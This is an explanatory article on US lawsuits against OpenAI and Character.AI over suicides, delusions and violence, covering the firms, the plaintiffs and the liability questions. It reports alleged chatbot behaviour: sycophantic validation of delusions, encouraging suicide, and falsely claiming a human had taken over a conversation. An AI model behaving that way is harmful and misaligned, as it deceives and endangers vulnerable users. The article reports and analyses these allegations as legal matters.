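# The Social Media Victims Law Center's chatbot cases and the parallel suits by other firms

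## Who brought the chatbot harm suits, and how are the firms connected?

The chatbot harm suits are American lawsuits over suicides, delusions and violence that the plaintiffs blame on conversations with AI chatbots. Most are against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An earlier set is against Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The plaintiffs are parents, spouses, estates and users who survived. Their lawyers filed the first suit in October 2024 and were still filing more in October 2026.

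Several firms brought the suits. The Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a Seattle plaintiffs' firm, filed seven cases against OpenAI on 6 November 2025 with a non-profit, the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP). TJLP had earlier helped another firm file *Raine v. OpenAI*, the August 2025 suit over the death of a California teenager, and this connects SMVLC to that case. SMVLC is not counsel in *Raine* or in either of the two suits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

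| Filed | Case | Court | Plaintiffs' lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court, Florida | SMVLC, TJLP |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine v. OpenAI | State court, San Francisco | Edelson PC; TJLP at first |
| 6 November 2025 | Shamblin v. OpenAI | State court, Los Angeles | SMVLC, TJLP, Lanier Law Firm |
| 6 November 2025 | Fox, Madden and Brooks v. OpenAI (three cases) | State court, Los Angeles | SMVLC, TJLP |
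| 6 November 2025 | Lacey, Enneking and Irwin v. OpenAI (three cases) | State court, San Francisco | SMVLC, TJLP |
| December 2025 | First County Bank v. OpenAI (the Adams estate case) | State court, San Francisco | Edelson PC |
| About three weeks later | Lyons v. OpenAI (the Soelberg estate case) | Federal court, San Francisco | Hagens Berman |

### The Character.AI cases

SMVLC opened in 2021 in response to the harm social media was doing to young people's mental health. Its lawyers, led by founder Matthew Bergman, rely on product liability law. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product even without proof that the maker was careless. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product, so every copy has it. Failure to warn means the maker did not disclose a danger it knew or should have known about.

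TJLP takes the same approach but has a wider scope. It describes itself as a women-led litigation and advocacy organisation for communities harmed by technology products (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). Meetali Jain directs the organisation, which is now called Tech Justice Law.

Much of the partnership's history comes from a memorandum that SMVLC and TJLP wrote on 14 November 2025, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The firms say they began investigating chatbot harms in July 2024. In October 2024 they sued Character.AI, its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide at 14. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports Garcia's allegation that the chatbot told Sewell to "come home" after he expressed suicidal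 thoughts, and that it did not direct him to a helpline.

By November 2025 the two firms had six cases against Character.AI pending in federal courts. In Garcia's case, the court had ruled that the chatbot counted as a product for her product liability claims, the National Law Review reports.

### Raine, and TJLP's departure

Edelson PC, a Chicago firm with an office in San Francisco, handled privacy and copyright cases before it took on chatbot cases. Its founder, Jay Edelson, won a $650 million settlement from Facebook over face-recognition data, according to Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026). He was also one of the chief negotiators of the $1.5 billion settlement with the AI company Anthropic over copyrighted books.

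On 26 August 2025, Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) together sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on behalf of Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died that April. The joint announcement, TJLP's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), credits the Center for Humane Technology with providing technical expertise.

The product at issue was GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in Adam's conversations. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024. One of the features the Raines object to is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong or in danger. OpenAI conceded a version of this problem in late April 2025, when it withdrew a week-old update to GPT-4o that had made the model, in the company's words, "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI released that update after Adam's death, so it cannot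 explain his conversations, and the Raines have to show that the model was already defective before the update.

The lawyers give different accounts of how Raine began. In the memorandum, SMVLC and TJLP wrote that TJLP was investigating and preparing the first case against OpenAI in the summer of 2025, that the case built in large part on the findings and claims against Character.AI, and that TJLP then joined with Edelson PC to file it. Edelson told Lawdragon that the case "came to us" and that it rests on "the core legal theories that we all learned in law school", which suggests that it borrowed little from earlier suits. Edelson PC's (2026) survey of its own AI cases does not mention TJLP.

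Both accounts may be correct but incomplete, since a family can approach one firm while another organisation already has the research. Lawyers from both organisations are listed as counsel on the front page of Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), which confirms that both worked on the case.

Each side also had a motive. SMVLC and TJLP were asking for one judge to hear Raine together with their own cases, and that request looks more natural if the cases have a common origin. Edelson PC was writing for prospective clients, and it overstates its record when it lists among its filings "the first wrongful death case against an AI company". Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI. The firm's narrower claim, to have filed the first such case against OpenAI, is accurate.

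Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025, lists only Edelson lawyers, so TJLP had left the case within about eight weeks of the first filing. SMVLC and TJLP confirm in the memorandum that TJLP left, and say it took part in every stage of preparing and filing the original complaint. Neither document includes a reason for the departure.

### The November suits and the Connecticut cases

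Two weeks after that amended complaint, TJLP sued OpenAI again, this time with SMVLC, its older partner. The two firms filed seven cases on the same day, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. The Lanier Law Firm, a plaintiffs' trial firm with an office in Westlake Village, California, joined them in one of the cases, Shamblin.

Eight days later, SMVLC and TJLP petitioned to have all seven cases heard alongside Raine. OpenAI supported the petition, but Edelson's clients objected, which put TJLP in opposition to its former co-counsel. A judge granted the petition in February 2026.

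The memorandum supporting that petition is useful but contains careless errors. In one passage, SMVLC and TJLP date the Raine filing to August 2026, though the court stamped the complaint 26 August 2025 and their own case list has the right year. They give Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another; their press release of 6 November gives 26. They also list a wrongful death claim for two plaintiffs who are alive. These errors don't affect the history of the firms, but dates and ages from the memorandum need a second source.

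In December 2025 Edelson PC filed the Adams estate case for First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, 83. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. The suit named OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft as defendants, and Edelson PC calls it the first wrongful death case to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

About three weeks later Hagens Berman, a plaintiffs' firm with lawyers in Seattle and Berkeley, sued OpenAI in federal court for Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the mother's estate and the son's estate have different lawyers in different court systems, and that each blames ChatGPT for a different death. The first suit alleges that ChatGPT made Soelberg dangerous, while the second presents him as a victim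 himself.

The firms have kept to these groupings since. In May 2026, Tech Justice Law and SMVLC, with a Yale Law School project, announced a suit by parents who blame ChatGPT's medical advice for their son's fatal overdose. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists the suit among its press releases. That October, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

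Edelson PC has moved towards cases involving violence against third parties. In March 2026 it sued over Google's Gemini chatbot on behalf of a father who alleges that his son, a Florida man, attempted a mass-casualty attack before his suicide. In April it filed a case against OpenAI over stalking, and then seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families in those suits allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account months before the shooting and did not tell the police.

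### The people in the cases

In a wrongful death action, close relatives sue for their own losses, such as companionship, financial support and funeral costs. In a survival action, the dead person's successors pursue the claim that person could have brought if still alive, which covers suffering and losses before death. The Raines bring both. Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks survived and sue over their own injuries.

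What follows about the conversations is allegation. A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs say happened, before any court has tested it.

**Adam Raine**, 16, of Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about anxiety and thoughts of suicide. His parents allege that it drew him away from his family, gave him information about ending his life and offered to draft a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a November 2025 court filing in which the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had risk factors years before he used it.

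**Amaurie Lacey**, 17, of Georgia, also turned to ChatGPT for help. His father, Cedric, alleges that ChatGPT caused addiction and depression and eventually counselled the boy on suicide, according to Ortutay (2025), in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*.

Zane Shamblin, 23, of Texas, died by suicide. His parents, Christopher and Alicia, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself, and their complaint is the only one of the seven in which SMVLC and TJLP invoke California's manslaughter statute.

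**Joshua Enneking**, 26, of Florida, died in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* focuses on ChatGPT's statement to him that a detailed, imminent plan would lead to police intervention. According to that account, he spent hours on his last day supplying such a plan, but nobody came. His mother, Karen, brings the case.

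Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon, died by suicide. His wife, Jennifer Fox, alleges that ChatGPT had brought on a delusional disorder. The case is listed under her surname, not his.

Jacob Irwin, 30, of Wisconsin, and Hannah Madden, 32, of North Carolina, allege that ChatGPT caused their delusions and suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law Project says the harms to survivors in these suits include involuntary commitment, damage to professional reputation and debt, but does not specify who suffered which.

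**Allan Brooks**, 48, of Ontario, Canada, had used ChatGPT for more than two years as what he calls a "resource tool." He alleges that it then changed without warning and drew him into delusions, though he had no history of mental illness, and that he lost money and his reputation as a result.

The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that her son's months of conversations with ChatGPT deepened his paranoia and confirmed his belief that she was a threat to him. The complaint does not describe Adams herself as a ChatGPT user.

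**Stein-Erik Soelberg**, 56, was a former technology worker who divorced in 2018 and had struggled with alcohol. His estate alleges that ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy and that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and finally convinced him his mother was trying to kill him.

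## What do the complaints allege in common, and where do they differ?

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI share the basic allegation that the company designed GPT-4o to keep people talking, cut short its safety testing and gave no adequate warning, and that users became dependent or deluded as a result. The suits differ mainly in who was hurt, which statutes the lawyers invoke and whom they sue besides OpenAI.

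Some of the overlap is almost word for word. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025) for the Raines lists five features of GPT-4o that allegedly fostered dependence. SMVLC and TJLP repeat the list in the November 2025 memorandum that accompanies the Superior Court of California's order. TJLP worked on both documents, which likely explains the match.

### From design choices to harm

The five features are persistent memory, a humanlike manner, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Adam Raine left it on. His parents allege that GPT-4o stored his beliefs and preferences and used them to shape replies that would appeal to him. Phrases such as "I understand" gave an impression of care. When he mentioned suicide, the model's replies expressed concern but continued the discussion. Eventually he and the model were exchanging more than 650 messages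 a day. Memory and constant availability are ordinary in consumer software, so the plaintiffs' case depends on the combined effect of the five features.

The Raines also allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and that he moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May. They say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They cite unnamed "reports" for the one-week figure, so they will need OpenAI's internal records to prove it. The allegation appears again in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who survived.

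The Raines have better evidence on testing from OpenAI's own system card, a report of safety results, for its next model, GPT-5, published in August 2025. It shows that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before launch. Even if they are wrong, the lower score matters because the features they object to encourage long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

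The complaints differ on the last step, the injury. In Raine, dependence on the chatbot allegedly ended in suicide. Brooks and the Soelberg estate allege delusions, so they need a somewhat different account of sycophancy, in which the model agreed with false beliefs and elaborated on them.

### How the legal claims use this argument

California has two tests for a design defect, and the Raines rely on both. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines argue that no ordinary consumer expects a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give him instructions for suicide.

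The other test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and it helps plaintiffs to show that a safer design was available. ChatGPT refused requests for song lyrics and copyrighted books, so the Raines argue that OpenAI could have built a similar block for conversations about suicide. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a suicidal person might be worse off if the chatbot simply ended the conversation, while a user who can't get a lyric loses very little.

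The Raines also cite OpenAI's moderation software, which they say flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. No safeguard ended the conversations. But their amended complaint adds that the same software gave his final photograph a self-harm score of zero. That score is good evidence that the safeguard was defective, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's systems detected the danger that night.

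To prove failure to warn, the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger and that a warning would have made a difference. The Raines argue that they would have monitored Adam's use or stopped it. Adults such as Shamblin and Brooks had no parent supervising them, so their lawyers need to show that the users themselves, or someone close to them, would have acted on a warning.

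**Negligence** concerns the company's conduct. The rushed launch matters most here because, unlike in a strict liability claim, a jury has to decide whether a reasonably careful company would have released GPT-4o on that timetable.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Raines call OpenAI's conduct unlawful because state law makes it a crime to aid a suicide and forbids practising psychology without a licence. They call it unfair because California generally requires a parent to be involved in a minor's counselling, and fraudulent because OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe.

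The Raines seek little money under this claim, only a refund of Adam's subscription. Its value is the court order they also seek, which would require age verification, parental consent, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

### Five of the cases compared

In this table, "core claims" means strict product liability and negligence, each for design defect and failure to warn, plus a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The claims listed for the two Connecticut cases come from a summary in the Daily Journal (2026), a California legal newspaper.

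| Case | Person harmed | Claims | Defendants | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Distinctive point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide | Core claims, wrongful death, survival | OpenAI, Altman, unnamed employees and investors | Edelson PC; TJLP at first | Alleges that OpenAI removed suicide safeguards |
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23, who died by suicide | Core claims, negligence per se, wrongful death, survival | OpenAI, Altman | SMVLC, TJLP, Lanier Law Firm | Cites the manslaughter statute |
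| Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48, who survived | Core claims | OpenAI, Altman | SMVLC, TJLP | Delusions, lost money and reputation |
| Adams estate | Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son killed her | Core claims, wrongful death, survival | OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft, unnamed employees and investors | Edelson PC | The user killed someone else |
| Soelberg estate | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, who killed his mother and himself | Core claims, wrongful death, survival | OpenAI, Altman, unnamed employees and investors | Hagens Berman | The user's own estate is suing |

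Later complaints have reused the list of claims in Raine. For example, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, lists the same seven claims in the same order.

### Aiding suicide, manslaughter and the survivors

The four November suits that involve a death, Shamblin, Fox, Lacey and Enneking, also allege negligence per se, a way of proving carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm. They cite section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide.

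The Raines cite the same statute, but only under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets them win a refund and a court order. SMVLC and TJLP use it to support a claim for damages, so the statute matters much more in their complaints.

The difficulty is the word "deliberately", because even if ChatGPT's replies encouraged a suicide, the plaintiffs have to connect those replies to a deliberate act by OpenAI. They can argue that the company chose to keep the model talking to suicidal users, but OpenAI can reply that its written rules prohibited the model from encouraging self-harm.

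Shamblin's parents also cite section 192(b), on involuntary manslaughter, which does not require an intent to kill. That may be why their lawyers added it, although it would not explain why the other three suits lack it. The standard is still demanding, because it requires more than ordinary carelessness.

Shamblin also alleges that ChatGPT falsely told the user a human was taking over the conversation, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm McGuireWoods. A jury may find this easier to assess than an allegation of sycophancy, because whether a human took over is a question of fact, while people can disagree about when friendliness becomes sycophancy.

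Brooks, Madden and Irwin survived, so the law on aiding suicide does not fit their cases. Brooks can testify about how the conversations affected him and whether a warning would have stopped him. OpenAI can also question him, and he has to connect particular financial losses and damage to his reputation with the delusions. That could be difficult where his own decisions also contributed to a loss.

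### What changed in Raine

The Raines amended their complaint on 22 October 2025. Their side's news alert, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), announced a change of theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". But both versions make the same seven claims. In both, the Raines also seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish a defendant, and accuse OpenAI of acting with "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

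Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* adds allegations about the rules OpenAI writes for its models' behaviour, now called the Model Spec. According to the complaint, OpenAI told ChatGPT from July 2022 to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI issued new rules telling the model to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved them to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

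This history supports the Raines less clearly than the news alert suggests. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The Raines read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which is broader than those words. The May 2024 rules also required ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources. According to the alert, the February revision downgraded the ban on encouraging self-harm, but the lawyers acknowledge in the amended complaint that ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

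The lawyers also give inconsistent dates for when OpenAI dropped the refusal rule. They put it in May 2024 in their account of the facts, but in February 2025 in the design defect claim. OpenAI is likely to use this inconsistency in its defense.

Adam's use rose sharply after the February change. The Raines count a few dozen chats a day in January and 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. The timing fits their theory, but his condition could also have been getting worse for other reasons. The date on a published set of rules also doesn't prove when the model's behaviour changed.

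Even so, the amendment strengthens the case for punitive damages. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and conscious disregard for safety can count as malice. A jury may find malice more readily if a company removed a safeguard than if it tested too little. Ostrovsky (2025) also noted in TIME that the new theory could raise the damages.

Altman's personal role also matters because a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if a senior decision-maker took part in it, authorised it or approved it afterwards. Proving that Altman himself overruled the safety staff would therefore greatly strengthen the Raines' case for punitive damages. They seek those damages through the claims they inherited from Adam, and only ordinary damages for their own loss.

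### OpenAI's answer on causation

In its answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI relies on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and on the more than 100 referrals to help that Bloomberg Law reported. The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious problem for the family's case. Their amended complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But the Raines don't have to prove ChatGPT was the only cause. They allege it was a "substantial factor", so a jury would have to decide how much it added to a risk that already existed. That may be the hardest factual question in the case, because no expert can test what would have happened without the chatbot.

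The referrals help OpenAI less than their number suggests, because Adam used ChatGPT regularly for about seven months and was sending more than 300 messages in a single day by the end. His parents allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even at the start of an exchange, and that it continued the conversation after mentioning help. Both sides could be right about the count, but what ChatGPT wrote when Adam described an attempt or a plan matters more, and the passages the Raines quote are damaging. OpenAI responds that they quote selectively, according to TechSpot.

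The company also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It cites terms that restrict use by people under 18, forbid seeking advice on self-harm and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* also quotes a term stating that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk".

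The misuse and contract arguments are the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. Misuse is a much weaker defence when the maker could have foreseen it, and OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users. The contract argument is also hard to use against a 16-year-old, because California generally lets minors void their contracts. It might work better against an adult such as Brooks.

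In a stronger version of the misuse argument, OpenAI says that Adam disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. A jury could assign him some of the responsibility if the full chats show that he did this often, but the argument is much weaker if the safeguards failed even when he was open about his plans.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and said that the company's lawyers "abjectly ignore all of the damning facts", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family also accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. This reply about OpenAI's conduct supports the negligence claim but does not establish how much ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

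### When the user kills someone else

The Adams estate has an extra step to prove. It alleges that ChatGPT deepened Soelberg's delusions and that the delusions turned him against his mother, whom he killed.

Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the complaint. When the printer in Adams's home office blinked, ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that it was a surveillance device and that Adams knew it was being used against him. Soelberg also believed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. According to the estate, ChatGPT treated this as part of an assassination plot.

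The estate blames these replies on a design decision, alleging that OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises and told it to keep conversations going when danger arose. The amended claim in Raine is similar but concerns suicidal thoughts rather than delusions.

OpenAI can argue that it owed Adams no duty because she was not its customer. The lawyers in Raine describe a negligence duty to "all foreseeable users", which would not cover her. Her estate has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen a danger to people around a delusional user. Strict liability favours her estate more on this point, because California courts have let injured bystanders sue over defective products since 1969. The law firm WSHB also treats foreseeability as central, asking whether a developer can be liable for a product that foreseeably amplifies delusion or paranoia.

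Even if OpenAI owed a duty, the killing could break the chain of causation. Courts often treat a deliberate crime by another person as the legal cause of the harm, unless the defendant should have anticipated it. This is why the Daily Journal called liability for a third party's violence a novel product liability question. Edelson told Courthouse News of "numerous incidents" in which AI had drawn unstable people into conspiracies. Those incidents help the estate on this point only if OpenAI knew or should have known about them before the deaths in August 2025.

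The estate's evidence is also incomplete. It relies on conversations that Soelberg posted on social media, and those chats do not show him discussing killing his mother, Adams, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full chat history. Until the estate gets that history, it can point to chats in which ChatGPT allegedly made Adams look like an enemy, but it cannot show that ChatGPT suggested or discussed violence against her.

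Edelson PC's later suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting are stronger on foreseeability. The families allege that an OpenAI safety team judged the future shooter a credible and specific threat and urged the company's leaders to notify the police. A specific warning about one user is much better evidence of foreseeability than a general risk that some users are delusional. In its 2026 survey of its cases, Edelson PC also lists aiding and abetting among the claims.

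Soelberg's own estate relies on the same conversations but doesn't need to establish a duty to a bystander, because he was the user. In the excerpt Hagens Berman published, Soelberg wrote that he had kept resisting ChatGPT's claims that he was a genius with divine powers of observation. ChatGPT answered with more praise, calling him the one person in a thousand who sees what others miss. If the full chats confirm that he resisted at first, they would support the argument that the model added to his delusions as well as repeating them. But his mental health had been declining since 2018, so OpenAI can point to earlier illness, as it did in Raine.

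Both estates allege that ChatGPT made Soelberg's delusions worse, but their interests differ over his responsibility. A jury that assigns much of the fault to him could reduce what either estate recovers, and his estate also has to ask for compensation even though he killed someone.

Of the five cases in the table, only the Adams estate's suit names Microsoft, OpenAI's close business partner, as a defendant. It accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to Fortune. In Raine, Edelson PC had sued unnamed investors who allegedly pressed OpenAI to launch early. The Adams complaint makes a similar accusation against a named company with far greater resources. Investing in OpenAI would not normally make Microsoft liable for OpenAI's products, so the estate needs evidence of what Microsoft knew about the testing and what it approved.

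## Can a chatbot maker be sued as the maker of a defective product?

A federal judge in Florida has let one such suit go ahead, but no California court appears to have decided the question for ChatGPT. Chatbot makers have three objections that could end or narrow the cases before a jury hears them. They argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product, that the First Amendment protects its output as speech, and that Section 230, a 1996 federal law on online content, makes them immune.

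If ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs lose their strict liability claims but may keep their negligence claims. A successful speech or Section 230 defence could defeat nearly all of their claims.

### Product or service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the San Francisco proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Strict liability covers only products, and precedent favors OpenAI. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service.

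The plaintiffs reply that the harm came from OpenAI's design choices. Vandana Joshi, who is suing OpenAI in Florida over a fatal shooting at Florida State University, adds that the company itself has described ChatGPT as a product. The lawyer Rinkerman (2026) summarises her complaint in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*.

The main ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the app is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims come from defects in it, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the passage in full.

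Conway drew on two earlier cases. In the first, a mother claimed that the video game Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son. A Connecticut federal court ruled in 2002 that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. In the second, a person hit by a Lyft driver sued, and a Florida court ruled in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app.

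Garcia's complaint concerned both content and design. She objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that she also objected to characters with human mannerisms, missing age checks, and the lack of a filter for indecent material or a way to report problems. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

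This reasoning favors plaintiffs. Almost any harmful reply is possible only because of some design choice, so a broad reading would leave little of the exception for ideas and expressions. Garcia's lawyers left out the exception when they announced, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), that Character.AI's language model is a product. Mondaq describes the question as still open after the ruling. More accurately, Conway treated the app as a product for some claims, on facts she had to assume were true.

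Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Google had allegedly helped build its own models into the app. The Adams estate may find this useful against Microsoft, but it would need to show that Microsoft had a similar role in building ChatGPT, not just that it approved a release. But Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

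A California judge can find Conway's opinion persuasive but does not have to follow it, because a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Conway was also applying Florida's product liability law, while the San Francisco plaintiffs rely on California's. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume the plaintiff's allegations were true and decide only whether they would add up to a valid claim. In July 2025 Conway refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal.

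### What California judges have done with social media

In March 2023, a California trial court in Jacobs v. Meta found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" and dismissed a claim of negligent design. OpenAI can cite the result, but the reasoning helps it less because the court stressed that Facebook connects its users to one another. ChatGPT users are talking to OpenAI's own software.

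The federal judge handling social media cases in Northern California took another approach that year, asking whether each feature the plaintiffs challenged was a product and declining to classify whole platforms. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs' main claims targeted features, not other people's posts.

This approach would suit the complaints about memory, age checks and the lack of an automatic end to conversations about suicide, since a lawyer can describe all of these without quoting the chatbot's replies. It suits Brooks's complaint less well, because his lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project (2025) call the whole of ChatGPT-4o the "defective product at issue", and a judge might make them break the product into parts.

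The closest precedent is probably *Social Media Cases* (Kuhl, 2023), an October ruling by Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles California's coordinated social media cases in Los Angeles. She held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claim go ahead. She applied California law in the same kind of proceeding as the one in San Francisco. If the judge there followed her, the Raines would lose the two of their seven claims that allege strict liability.

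If a court accepts OpenAI's "service" label, OpenAI would win an important point, but the plaintiffs could still argue that it was negligent. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling the label "dispositive" if accepted. The negligence argument could still fail, since the court in Jacobs dismissed a negligence claim too.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs have to identify the defect. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. The National Law Review suggests that this could make it hard to tie a harmful reply to a particular design choice. But the plaintiffs may not need to explain every word, because OpenAI's own tests of different versions could show whether its training or written rules made dangerous replies more likely.

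Google is making a related argument against Joel Gavalas, the father in Edelson PC's Gemini case. The company said in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable basis for product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

Congress could also change the law. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide.

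### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Character.AI compared Garcia's suit to earlier ones over music, films and video games, which courts had dismissed. It argued that the First Amendment bars liability for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly leads to suicide. The argument relies on users' right to receive speech, so it does not require a chatbot to have rights of its own.

Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' rights. But she declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. TJLP went further than the ruling in its statement, saying that the outputs are not protected because no human intention lies behind them. Conway did not decide that, and another company can still try to give the explanation that these defendants did not.

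OpenAI might argue that its staff express human judgements when they choose a model's tone and values. But the more OpenAI presents ChatGPT's replies as its own expression, the harder it becomes to argue in its defence that they are someone else's content under Section 230.

Even if a court accepts that the replies are speech, the plaintiffs could still win. People can recover damages for harm caused by some kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation, and it isn't obvious that requiring an age check restricts what a chatbot may say. Kuhl ruled in 2023 that the First Amendment did not bar the negligence claim against the social media companies.

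The argument is now before a Florida court in Joshi's case. OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss her suit, saying among other things that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi responded in October that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

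### Section 230

Section 230 protects online services from liability for "speaking or publishing third-party content", in the words of a California court (*Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct*, 2024). If one member of a forum urges another to kill himself, the family generally can't hold the forum liable as the publisher of that message.

Section 230 immunity does not extend to a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. It fits ChatGPT poorly because OpenAI's own model writes the replies. Joshi made this point in her complaint, before OpenAI had answered it.

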